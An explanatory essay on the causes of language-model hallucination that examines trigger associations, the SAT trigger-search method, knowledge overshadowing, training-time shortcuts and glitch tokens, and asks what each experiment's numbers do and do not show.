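According to Sun and colleagues, a model confidently gives a false answer when that answer's association is much stronger than the true one's. When the two are about equal, which answer it gives depends on random sampling. Citing Kalai and Vempala, they include very rare facts in this second case, because both associations are close to zero. Their example is a question to GPT-4o about a very obscure fact, to which the right answer was "his niece".

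Here the theory overlaps with the missing-facts explanation, but it can also separate two kinds of uncertainty that entropy does not distinguish. A model may be uncertain because it has strong, conflicting associations with "Honolulu" and "Chicago", or because Brenda Johnston never appeared in its training data and it has no association that points to a particular city.

For Johnston, however, only the difference between the Ψ of "Portland" and the Ψ of "Cleveland" is close to zero. Both values are large, because the words "was born in the city of" make each city far more likely than it is across all prompts. Even a guess made in complete ignorance depends on associations, because they lead the model to name a city.

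This breadth is also the theory's weakness. Sun and colleagues list fifteen causes of hallucination from earlier work and describe them all as associations. They attribute the "reversal curse", in which a model that learned "A is B" cannot answer questions about B, to learned associations running in one direction. On their account, a false premise in the prompt strengthens a false association, and outdated training text creates a wrong one. They prefer the word "association" to "shortcut" because hallucinations can also occur when associations are weak. If strong, weak and evenly matched associations can all produce a false answer, then observing one is not evidence for the theory.

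The definition of a subsequence also allows deleting zero tokens, so the whole prompt is a subsequence of itself. Even a model that used every word in the prompt correctly would be responding to a subsequence. The theory can therefore express both the trigger explanation and the missing-facts explanation of errors, and it becomes an alternative to the missing-facts explanation only with added restrictions.

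The theory needs some restrictions to be testable. The trigger would have to be a small part of the prompt, or the claim is empty. Its strength would have to be measured from the training text or from other prompts, so that nobody could set it after seeing the error. The theory should then predict which false answer a new prompt will produce, and how much less probable that answer will be when the trigger is removed. A false answer that a model gives repeatedly, although no short fragment favours it over the alternatives, would count against the theory. So would a fragment with a high measured Ψ that changed nothing when inserted into new prompts. The NeurIPS abstract by Sun and colleagues partly meets these requirements by calling the winning associations "more frequent", because one can count frequencies in a public training text before running the model.

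In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose a related but more specific theory, in which a model first picks out a "key", a salient cue in the prompt, and then retrieves a task associated with it. They analyze prompts that present two candidates and include one decisive detail that rules out one of them. They assume that the rest of the prompt doesn't change how plausible the model finds each candidate relative to the other. The model then chooses between the candidates according to how often each appears in the pretraining text. If the wrong candidate is nine times as common as the right one and all else is equal, the model should choose it about 90% of the time, regardless of the decisive detail.

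Taken literally, the prediction that frequency alone determines the answer is probably false. In tests where models had to tell apart two similar scientists, the best of eight configurations erred on only 2.5% of the questions. If the decisive detail had no influence, the right scientist would have to be much better known than the other in nearly every pair. It is more plausible that the detail matters but frequency can outweigh it, though this version needs an estimate of how much frequency matters.

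### Knowledge overshadowing

Work on "knowledge overshadowing" supplies such a figure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that set two conditions at once. (They are a different group from the one that wrote the survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*.) Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, Olmo-7B listed Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The condition "AI scientist" had overshadowed "female". In general, condition A overshadows condition B when

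p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A),

so that the model answers nearly as if B were not there.

A count of Olmo's training text found 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. This weakens the example, because a model might ignore "female" either because the other condition outweighed it or because the text contained little about women in the field. The controlled experiments distinguish these explanations better because their training data always contained the right answer.

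They fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further, on invented facts. In one task, the models had to give the date of an event, and the answers were random future dates, so nothing learned in pretraining could help. Each training set contained many examples of one kind of prompt and few of a similar kind that needed a different answer. The relative hallucination rate is how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gave that answer where it was correct. The table shows this rate, in per cent, for two of the models at four ratios of common to rare examples. The last task used random tokens instead of sentences.

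| Task | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of an event | Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Date of an event | Pythia-410M | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Place of an event | Llama-2-7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Place of an event | Pythia-410M | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |
| Random tokens | Llama-2-7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Random tokens | Pythia-410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 |

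The rate rose with the ratio in every row. The measure counts only errors in which the model gives the answer that belongs to the more common prompt, so random guesses among dates would hardly ever count.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, fitted a formula to this relationship. They trained models from scratch on artificial data, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, and found that

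R = α log(P / P_c),

where R is the relative hallucination rate, P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P_c are constants that the fit determines. Each doubling of the ratio should add the same amount to the error rate. They found the same form for the size of the model and for relative length, which is the number of tokens in the shared part of the prompt and the distinguishing part together, divided by the number in the distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the word "singer" is one token out of seven, so the relative length is 7. A model completed that prompt with "Kim Jong Un".

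With constants from the artificial data, the formula predicted error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%. It is still an approximation. In the 2024 results for places, Llama-2-7B's error rate rose by 8.4 points from 25:1 to 50:1 and by 6.6 points from 50:1 to 100:1, roughly as the formula predicts. For dates, it rose by 8.4 and 11.7 points, faster than the logarithm of the ratio. On random tokens, the rate reached 100%, and a rate defined this way has little or no room to rise further.

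Overshadowing is a distinct explanation because its formula contains only the ratio of the competing facts' frequencies. It predicts frequent errors even about a fact that appears 1,000 times in the training text, if a competing fact appears 100,000 times. It could therefore explain errors about well-known facts such as Obama's birthplace, which the singleton bounds do not.

Model size might also help distinguish the two explanations. Larger models should retain more facts and so make fewer errors from ignorance, but both papers report that larger models overshadow more. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the ratio. Llama-2-7B did worse than Pythia-410M throughout the table, but the two models come from different families and were trained on different text. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random tokens rose only from 77.3% at 160 million parameters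 to 82.1% at 2.8 billion, and at a ratio of 100:1 the smallest model did worse than the largest.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing is overgeneralisation, in which the model learns a pattern from the shared tokens and applies it even where the distinguishing token should have ruled it out. In the 2024 experiments, increasing weight decay led to more hallucinations, which supports this explanation because weight decay is a penalty on large parameters that developers use to help models generalise.

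None of this shows that the model had retained the right answer, even though its training data contained it. The most useful evidence comes from a remedy that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025. It runs the prompt a second time with the neglected word masked and subtracts the resulting log-probabilities from those for the full prompt, which isolates the neglected word's contribution. On the date task, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 41.4% to 65.0% without any further training. For about a quarter of the questions, then, the model had information about the right date that the stronger association kept it from using. Some of the gain could come from eliminating the common answer, if that left few plausible dates. More than a third of the answers were still wrong, and the model may have lacked some of those facts altogether.

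Nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can count the training examples, so the evidence for these models is anecdotal. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, a thought experiment in which a cat may be alive or dead. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, still including the word "dead", it answered 50%. The model wasn't missing a fact, since the prompt contained everything relevant.

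### Shortcuts that form during training

The theories so far treat associations as fixed once the model is trained, whereas *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, follows how they change during training. It describes what a model has learned as a graph, with entities as points and learned transitions as the lines between them. On this description, a model searches the whole graph when it answers from memory, but only the part given in the prompt when the prompt supplies the facts.

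Early in training, the typical error is path reuse, in which the model follows a memorised path even though the prompt has ruled it out. For example, after reading a story in which the capital of France has moved to Lyon, the model might still answer "Paris". This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that training corrections can be much larger for common associations than for rare combinations with the context.

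Path compression comes later. When a model has often connected two concepts through a third, it may start to link them directly. For example, if text about Obama often leads to his early career, and from there to Chicago, a model that compresses this path links Obama directly to Chicago. It loses the intermediate step, which showed that the link was about his work, not his birth.

*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* reports that both errors can persist while the training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, continues to improve. The loss averages over all text, so it can fall while the answers to a few kinds of question get worse. The gradient result gives no reason to expect the second error, because in that result further training can only narrow the gaps between the model's estimates and the training text.

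The study also finds that some paths are hard to restore through fine-tuning once training has overwritten them. In such cases, both explanations of hallucination apply. A shortcut replaced the step that led to the fact, so the fact is missing from the finished model.

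## What a repeatable trigger would and would not prove

A researcher who suspects that part of a prompt triggers a false answer can insert that part into other texts and count how often the same answer appears. If the part has the same effect there, the trigger is context-general. This is stronger evidence than a single prompt can give, because almost any word in one prompt might affect the answer by accident. But a model that is only guessing can also repeat an answer, and correct answers depend on parts of the prompt too, so the count means little without a comparison.

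### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions of the two explanations in their pure forms.

| Test | If the model lacks the fact and guesses | If a trigger causes the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the suspected trigger into unrelated text | The false answer is about as common as without it | The false answer becomes much more common |
| Remove it from the original prompt | The model still gives a false answer | The true answer becomes much more common |
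| Sample the same prompt repeatedly | The answers vary | The same false answer keeps returning |
| Supply the missing fact | Nearly all errors disappear | Some errors remain, because the association competes with the fact |
| Compare rare facts with common ones | Errors concentrate on rare facts | Errors also affect common facts that have a much more common competitor |

Repeated sampling separates the explanations less sharply than the table suggests. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if fifteen sampled answers all mean the same as the greedy one. At a temperature of 1, an answer with a probability of 0.8 would pass this test only about 3.5% of the time. But the study uses a temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities before rescaling them. If each answer is a single token and the only alternative has a probability of 0.2, the answer's probability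 rises to 0.94, and it passes about 40% of the time. A model can therefore make a self-consistent error even when it is considerably uncertain.

Association and repetition do seem to be linked. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 and other models questions from SimpleQA, ten times each. They measured how much the Wikipedia articles mentioning the question's entities overlap with those mentioning the answer's entities. The greater the overlap, the more often the models repeated their most common answer. This fits the trigger explanation, but correct answers also tend to share articles with their questions, so overlap alone can't distinguish a trigger from ordinary recall.

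Sampling a model's answers is a better test of its uncertainty than judging their tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Some prompts left out what they were referring to, so a model that answered them had to guess. Wrong answers to these prompts contained a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to complete prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

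Supplying the missing fact in the prompt is informative mainly when the model still makes the error. If a prompt states that Obama was born in Honolulu and the model still answers "Chicago", the error can't be due to a lack of information. The result is harder to interpret when the fact is invented, as in a story where the French capital has moved to Lyon, because a model that answers "Paris" might be treating the story as fiction.

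A model that gets a rare fact wrong may still have it stored, so comparing rare facts with common ones is a less simple test than it looks. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gets it right after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model can also answer four questions about it without that text, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without writing out any reasoning first. Frontier models encoded rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

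The definitions exaggerate the difference between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after success on all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, 34% of the facts would not count as known. The encoding rate is also so close to 100% that it leaves little room for a gap between rare and popular facts. Still, the results are enough to undermine the common inference that a model lacks rare facts because it has a high error rate on them.

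### How often the answer appears anyway

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false answer appears in 45% of altered prompts that contain the suspected trigger. If the answer's base rate across prompts in general is 40%, the trigger makes it only 1.125 times as likely, and the association strength is Ψ = ln 1.125 ≈ 0.12. If the base rate is 1%, the trigger makes it 45 times as likely, and Ψ = ln 45 ≈ 3.8. The reproducibility score that Sun and colleagues define is 45% in both cases because, unlike Ψ, it is not divided by the base rate.

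A small difference also takes many prompts to detect. With 25 altered prompts, a rate of 45% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it can't be reliably distinguished from 40%. Detecting the difference would take roughly 1,500 prompts with the trigger and as many without it.

Ψ can also overstate a trigger's importance. If the trigger raises a false answer's probability from 0.001% to 0.5%, Ψ is 6.2, much higher than in the example above, but the false answer still appears for only one prompt in 200. Such a trigger has a real effect but explains very few errors, so judging its importance requires the error rate as well as the ratio.

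The choice of prompts for the base rate matters as much as the formula. Any question about a birthplace makes every city a likelier answer than it is across all prompts, so a fairer comparison uses prompts that ask the same kind of question without the suspected trigger. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows "was born in" in its training text. The whole phrase will look like a reliable trigger when it is inserted into different texts, but replacing "Adam Doe" with other names shows that the name contributes nothing.

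A model can also have a default answer that doesn't depend on any part of the question. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model learns such answers during fine-tuning, which often includes questions about things the model knows nothing about. The model has trouble learning the right answer to each of these questions, but it can reduce its average error by learning which answers such questions usually get. The paper calls this a "blind guess".

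"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" tested whether a model's answers to unfamiliar questions follow the answers given to such questions in its fine-tuning data. Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The correct option was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half, while all four options were correct equally often for familiar questions. On new questions, the model favoured the correct letter when the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities approached 50% for B and 50% for C, whichever option was right. Another version of the model was trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar.

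A model that lacks a fact can therefore give the same answer in many unrelated contexts. The base-rate check detects such a default answer because it is just as common without the suspected trigger. The check would not detect a guess that depends on a cue in the prompt, such as the apparent nationality of a name.

### What replaces the false answer

Removing the trigger and checking what the model writes instead shows whether the trigger caused the error or only selected which falsehood appeared. In the next table, also with invented numbers, a model gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace in 70% of its answers with the trigger present. Removing the trigger reduces this to 5% in every case.

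| Prompt | Honolulu | Chicago | Another city | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 10% | 70% | 15% | 5% |
| Without it, if the true answer takes over | 80% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Without it, if other falsehoods take over | 10% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Without it, if abstaining takes over | 10% | 5% | 15% | 70% |

If correct answers rise from 10% to 80% when the trigger is removed, the trigger caused the error, since the model could give the true answer without it. If Denver and Boston replace Chicago, the model would have been wrong anyway, and the trigger only determined which wrong answer it gave. If the model starts to abstain, the trigger caused it to answer but did not cause its failure to give the true answer. Reporting only that "Chicago" fell from 70% to 5% does not distinguish these cases.

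*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) makes a similar point about explaining a model's next word. Asking why a model wrote "barking" tends to single out the word just before it, but asking why it wrote "barking" instead of "crying" is more informative. To find the cause of the error in the Obama sentence, we would ask why the model wrote "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Comparing "Chicago" with "Denver" would explain only why it gave one wrong city rather than another.

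Removing a suspected trigger may also remove information that the model needs for the true answer. Without Obama's name, for example, the sentence no longer has a correct completion, so a rise in other falsehoods would prove nothing. A better test replaces the name with "the 44th president of the United States", which keeps the question the same.

The other problem is redundancy. If a prompt mentions both Obama's name and his years as a senator from Illinois, either might be enough to produce "Chicago". Removing only one would then leave the error in place, and a researcher who tried each in turn would conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses this problem, called overdetermination, mainly for the internal components of neural networks, where redundancy is very common, but argues that it affects any intervention on one of many possible causes. Researchers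 can address it by removing fragments in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of fragments.

### Correct answers, known facts and the words of the question

A search for triggers should measure correct answers in the same way as false ones. If the fragments behind correct answers are as repeatable as those behind false ones, repeatability describes how the model answers in general and does not explain its errors.

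Correct answers often depend on superficial cues. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born or because her name looks Swedish. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that the model GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on such cues. In another check, they found 365 facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

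This control supports the trigger explanation only if false answers differ measurably from correct ones. For example, the fragments that produce false answers might have a higher Ψ, or they might more often omit the detail that rules the answer out, as "successful singer" omits the birthplace in the Elton John example.

Researchers also need separate results for facts that the model knows and facts that it lacks, because an average over both can hide a difference between them. Suppose that removing triggers raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 45% on a set of questions. Removal might help moderately on all the questions, or it might raise the share to 80% on the half where the model knows the fact and leave it at 10% on the other half. In the second case, triggers cause most of the errors about known facts and few of the errors about unknown facts.

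The words that pose the question also need to be considered separately. A search might find that "Brenda", "Johnston", "born" and "city" together produce "Portland" in texts about gardening, football and tax law. This only shows that the model gives the same answer when asked the same question in different contexts. The name identifies the person, so it is trivially a cue that works across contexts, for both true and false answers. Words that the question doesn't need, such as a passing mention of *The Lion King*, are better evidence of a trigger.

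Excluding every word of the question would be too strict, though. In the Obama example, his name is the most plausible trigger. A researcher can keep such a word as a candidate if the test separates what the word contributes to the question's meaning from its tendency to produce one particular answer. For example, the researcher could refer to Obama another way and check whether the model gives the true answer, or ask different questions about him and check whether the model wrongly answers "Chicago".

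### Failed and successful searches

A search that finds no repeatable trigger does not refute the pattern explanation, because the pattern may lie in the meaning of the text rather than in particular tokens. Saynova and colleagues mention a model that predicts, from the form of the name, that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea. Thousands of other names would lead to the same prediction, and many share no token with this one. A search that moves tokens between prompts could miss the pattern, or it could identify "Ji" and "Su" without showing that any Korean-sounding name would have the same effect.

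Researchers can test for such a cue by replacing it with different words of the same kind. If other Korean-sounding names produce "South Korea" and Finnish-sounding ones don't, the cue is the apparent origin of the name. Researchers have to specify the meaning they are testing before they run the experiment. Otherwise, they could attribute any failed search to a meaning that nobody has thought of yet.

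Finding a repeatable trigger does not refute the uncertainty explanation either, because a model that lacks a fact can still make the same guess whenever the same cue appears. Saynova and colleagues showed this with names from a name generator, about which the models could not have memorised anything. They counted a completion as stable if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the prompt. For each of three models, they collected more than 8,000 prompts with a stable completion that matched a known bias, such as one based on the name's apparent origin.

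To plant a trigger, Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and made surnames predict certain attributes with an adjustable strength ρ. When ρ is 0, those attributes are random, and when it is 0.9, the surname determines the attribute for 90% of people. They trained small models on 50 descriptions each of half these people. The models then learned to answer questions, and to write "I don't know" when asked about someone who had not appeared in training.

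The stronger the link between surnames and attributes, the less often the models abstained on questions about unknown people and the more often they confidently gave the answer that the surname suggested. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. The facts about these people were deliberately left out, yet the surname would still pass a test of repeatability, because it favours the same answer for everyone who has it. The surname also explains why the model chose that wrong answer and, at least in part, why it answered instead of abstaining.

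The models also became less accurate about people from their training text, possibly because the surname overrode facts they had learned. At ρ = 0.9, however, a model that relied on surnames alone would get at most roughly 10% of the linked attributes wrong. Any larger drop must have another cause, such as the model answering "I don't know" about people it had read about, which also counts as an error.

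### Under-trained tokens

The clearest examples of inputs that cause errors in almost any context are under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and on a smaller body of text. A username or piece of code that is frequent in that text can become its own token even if it hardly ever appears in the model's training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the start.

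A model represents each token as a vector, which training adjusts mainly when the token occurs. If a token never occurs, its vector stays near its initial value or shrinks toward zero. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used these signs to find tokens that might be undertrained, and in a model with public training text the signs closely matched how often each token had occurred. They then tested these candidates with repetitive prompts that make almost any normal token a very likely continuation, and counted a candidate as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. Typically, 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary failed this test.

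The fault depends on the model as well as the string. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained only in GPT-J, which had different training text. They also found that all of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many under-trained tokens. Some produced a different string and then failed to distinguish it from the one in the prompt, while others produced repetitive text.

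*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a broader test, which a token fails if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary failed, depending on the model. Most of these tokens are probably not under-trained in the original sense. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 9% of tokens failed the repetition task alone, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 0.4% in Llama 3 8B. Models also have difficulty spelling ordinary words, such as "DEEPSEEK", and counting their characters. The paper cites user reports that glitch tokens still affect current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

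Replacing a suspected token is an unusually clean way to test its effect, because the same letters can usually be split into different tokens without changing the text. In one example, a model describes "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly describes a library of icons when a space separates the two words. Replacing the token restores the relevant answer even without the space, so the token was keeping the model from using a fact it already had.

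Across ten models, suitable replacements repaired 85.10% of the tokens that had failed. In five models, they also raised average accuracy from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about entities in text containing such tokens. By the standard of the removal check, the tokens caused a large share of these errors. About 31% of the answers were still wrong, and the token may have been irrelevant to those. The results also depended heavily on the choice of replacement. In three models, splitting each token into the two pieces that form it repaired only 38–44%. Tang and colleagues got much better results by searching for the series of tokens that worked best, then checking it with different prompts.

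Under-trained tokens show that one small part of the input can make a model fail wherever it appears, even when the model has learned the relevant fact. In other respects, they are a poor analogy for ordinary factual errors. The model fails on them because it has learned almost nothing about them, whereas a trigger in Sun and colleagues' sense works through a learned association. Under-trained tokens also don't necessarily lead to one particular falsehood. The tokens in "Barack Obama", by contrast, appear in an enormous number of training sentences.

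## Searching for trigger subsequences in real prompts

Under-trained tokens seldom occur in everyday prompts, so they can't explain many everyday errors. Sun and colleagues looked instead for triggers made of ordinary tokens. Their method, Subsequence Association Trace (SAT), takes a prompt that a model answered falsely and searches for the part most likely to reproduce that answer. It then inserts this part into other texts to test whether the model gives the same answer again.

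### How the search works

The program first makes 512 altered versions of the prompt, replacing randomly chosen tokens in each with near neighbours, which are tokens the model represents with similar vectors. In Olmo-7B, the neighbours of "born" include "died" and "married", those of "6" are other digits, and those of "Samantha" are names such as "Stephanie" and "Melissa". Sun and colleagues considered using BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, to choose the new tokens, but decided against it because BERT tends to fill a blank the same way each time, which makes the versions too alike. For example, given "ap" and a blank, it can consistently produce "ple".

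The model under study then answers all 512 versions. To score a fragment, the program computes the share of answers that contain the false output, using only the versions that kept that fragment. It first scores each token of the prompt on its own and keeps the best 20. It then extends each of these by one more token from the prompt, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues with longer fragments. For a twenty-token prompt, this beam search computes at most 2,720 scores to reach a length of ten, while the prompt has 184,756 subsequences of that length. However, the search can miss a fragment whose tokens have no effect until all of them are present.

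Long fragments also get less reliable scores. If the program replaced each token with a probability of one half, a given five-token fragment would remain intact in about 16 of the 512 versions, and a nine-token fragment in about one. Chance would then strongly affect which long fragment scored highest. When Sun and colleagues varied the settings on Olmo-7B, more versions and a larger beam produced better fragments.

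The stated aim of the search is to find the fragment with the highest association strength, Ψ. When the false answer is fixed, the base rate in Ψ is the same for every fragment, so ranking fragments by Ψ is the same as ranking them by how often the answer appears when they are present. If the answer is very common, the top-ranked fragment may make almost no difference to how often it appears.

### Putting a fragment into other texts

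To test a fragment, Sun and colleagues build new prompts around it. They keep its tokens in order and surround them with new text, which they produce in four ways:

1. BERT fills blanks placed at random positions around the tokens.
2. Random tokens fill the blanks, which usually gives gibberish in several scripts.
3. GPT-4o-mini fills the blanks to make a coherent sentence, which need not be true.
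4. ChatGPT writes a "creative and uncommon sentence" that contains the tokens in order.

They make 25 texts in each way and count how many of the model's answers contain the false output. The reproducibility score is the average of the four rates:

S = ¼ Σ P(õ in the output | s̃ in the prompt, filler m),

where õ is the false output, s̃ the fragment, and the sum runs over the four fillers m. If the false output returns in 20 of the 25 BERT texts, 5 of the random ones, 15 of GPT-4o-mini's and 10 of ChatGPT's, the score is 50%.

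These tests change only the user's query and keep the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the query, the same. On a task about prime numbers, for example, the instruction is to answer yes or no and, if the answer is no, to give a factorisation. The model therefore still receives a clear request even when the query is mostly random tokens. When Sun and colleagues describe a test in which 75% of the tokens are random, they mean 75% of the query.

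### Results on seven tasks

The prompts came from HALoGEN, a benchmark of 10,923 prompts designed to expose hallucinations. Sun and colleagues tested Olmo-7B and a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on seven of its tasks. In most of these tasks, a program can check the answer, for instance by looking up whether a software package exists. FActScore, which relies on a language model, checks the biographies.

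They compared SAT with four attribution methods, which score each token by how much it contributed to an output in its original context. One takes the scores from the model's attention, and gradient SHAP calculates them from gradients. LIME and ReAgent change parts of the prompt and observe how the output changes. Each method selected half of the query's tokens, and all the fragments went through the same test. The table gives the reproducibility scores in per cent, with the best attribution method for each task.

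| Task | What the prompt asks for | Llama-70B, SAT | Llama-70B, best rival | Olmo-7B, SAT | Olmo-7B, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python program that uses existing packages | 47.5 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 33.5 |
| Biographies | A short life of a named person | 29.0 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| False presuppositions | A list of things that don't exist, such as two continents with a "v" in their names | 18.7 | 6.1 | 57.6 | 28.1 |
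| Primes | Whether a number is prime and, if not, its factors | 70.4 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 25.3 |
| Senators | Whether a state ever had a senator who attended a given university | 42.9 | 11.1 | 30.1 | 13.7 |
| Counting | How many items meet a condition, such as planets beginning with "m" | 86.8 | 58.4 | 75.5 | 64.1 |
| References | Academic sources that support a claim | 30.1 | 14.7 | 48.4 | 27.4 |

SAT averaged 46.5% for Llama-70B, compared with 19.8% for attention, the best rival method on that model. For Olmo-7B, SAT averaged 42.5%, and the best rival, gradient SHAP, averaged 27.5%. ReAgent did not finish on Llama-70B within ten days on an H100, a high-end AI processor.

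Sun and colleagues scored only the 100 prompts in each task for which the model most often repeated the same false output when it answered again. These make up about a tenth of the 6,645 prompts in the seven tasks. Guesses that change from one sample to the next were unlikely to be included. The experiment can therefore show that some stable errors persist when the context changes, but it can't show what share of all hallucinations do.

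The score also doesn't correct for the base rate, so it is hard to tell how much the fragments raised the probability of these errors. On the counting task, where SAT scored highest, the rival methods scored between 51% and 64%. If those figures are close to the base rate, SAT's fragments made the false outputs only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as likely, which corresponds to a Ψ below 0.5. The biographies support the trigger explanation much more strongly. With Llama-70B, no rival scored above 4.9% on them, so SAT's 29.0% suggests that its fragments made the false outputs about six or more times as likely, a Ψ of at least 1.8. But the rivals' fragments also contain half the query, so their scores are a poor substitute for a real base rate.

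The type of surrounding text made a limited difference. Averaged over the seven tasks, Olmo-7B's results were about 47% with BERT's filler, 46% with GPT-4o-mini's, 42% with ChatGPT's sentences and 36% with random tokens. Most of the effect remained even when the rest of the query was nonsense, which is good evidence that these errors don't depend on the exact wording of the original prompt.

Two results are less favourable. On the code task with random filler, SAT's fragments brought back Llama-70B's false output in 28.7% of texts, fewer than attention's (34.9%) or gradient SHAP's (33.8%). On the biography errors, Llama-70B's score was 48.0% with BERT's filler and 33.5% with random tokens, but only 7.6% in ChatGPT's sentences, where Olmo-7B's score was 9.4%. A name that produces a false birthplace when the query looks like a request for a biography seems to do so much less often in the middle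 of a story. A trigger that works across contexts should be at least as effective in ordinary prose as among random tokens.

Sun and colleagues also tried fragments of other lengths. When they kept only a quarter of the query, both models still reproduced the false output more than 20% of the time. They consider this particularly notable when the filler is random, because they argue that a weak association would have made the output very unlikely. That argument works only if the output is rare to begin with.

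### When the same string is a different answer

The examples in the preprint's appendix show what the program counted as a reproduction. One query asked how many planets have names that contain the letter "l". Llama-70B gave a muddled reply about the letter "C" and listed Mercury, Mars and Neptune. The search treated "Neptune" as the false output and returned the fragment "planets", "contains", "letter".

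Neptune then appeared in all four kinds of text. With random filler, the model answered as if the question were about the letter "T" and listed Earth, Saturn and Neptune, which all contain a "t". With BERT's filler, it gave the number of planets as eight and listed seven of them, including Neptune. A model that picked five of the eight planets at random would include Neptune 62.5% of the time, and one that picked three would include it 37.5% of the time. Such chance matches probably explain much of the high scores on the counting task, where many questions have only a few possible answers.

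The "Anno Domini" example has the same problem. Olmo-7B had to find references for the claim that "AD" means "After Death", and its list included a Wikipedia article called "Anno Domini". The title presumably counted as a hallucination because the checker looks for academic papers. In the new texts, the model correctly explained that "AD" stands for "Anno Domini", although some of the history it added was wrong. The score counts how often a string reappears, whether or not it is part of a false statement.

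In other examples the model does make a false statement, but the fragment contains the whole question. Asked whether 10463 is a prime number, a model replied that it isn't and gave the factors 103 and 101. The number is prime, and 103 × 101 is 10403. The fragment was the tokens "104", "63" and "prime". These are about half of the query's tokens but contain all of its content, and the request for a factorisation is in the system prompt. When the model was given a sentence that ChatGPT had written about mathematicians and the enigmatic figure 10463, it was answering the same question in more elaborate wording.

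The definition of a match on this task was also loose, since any product with 101 or 103 as a factor counted. With random filler, the digits ran together into 10310463, which the model factorised as 103 × 100101. This is also wrong, but it is a new error about a different number. The example fits neither explanation well, because a model can work out factors without having read them anywhere. Under Kalai and colleagues' theory, it would belong with letter-counting errors, which models make when they are too weak to fit the pattern.

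A fragment from the code task is a better candidate for a trigger. A user wanted to capture video from two cameras with Camera2, Android's camera interface. Llama-70B wrote a Python program that imported an "android" module, which the checker marked as false. The fragment kept the tokens that name the interface, and the model imported the module again when the fragment appeared in texts about image quality and mobile apps. The model had evidently learned that Camera2 belongs to Android, and it used this correct association to invent a Python module. But it may also not have learned that no such module exists, and the system prompt included an instruction to use modules, packages or libraries.

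The biography example shows most clearly how the two explanations overlap. Olmo-7B described Marie Alexandrine Becker, a Belgian serial killer, as a French writer and feminist born in Paris in 1845. The trigger subsequence was "bio", "Marie" and "rine" (from "Alexandrine"), and the false output was "born" followed by "France". When BERT's filler text changed the name to Marie Perrineau, Olmo-7B described a French actress.

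Olmo-7B probably knew little or nothing about Becker and guessed her nationality from her first names. Saynova and colleagues produced the same type of guess with names from a name generator. The fragment explains why the model wrote "France" rather than "Poland", and missing knowledge explains why it didn't write "Belgium". SAT tests only for tokens, so it can't show whether any French-looking name would have had the same effect.

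### GPT-4o and the Adam paper

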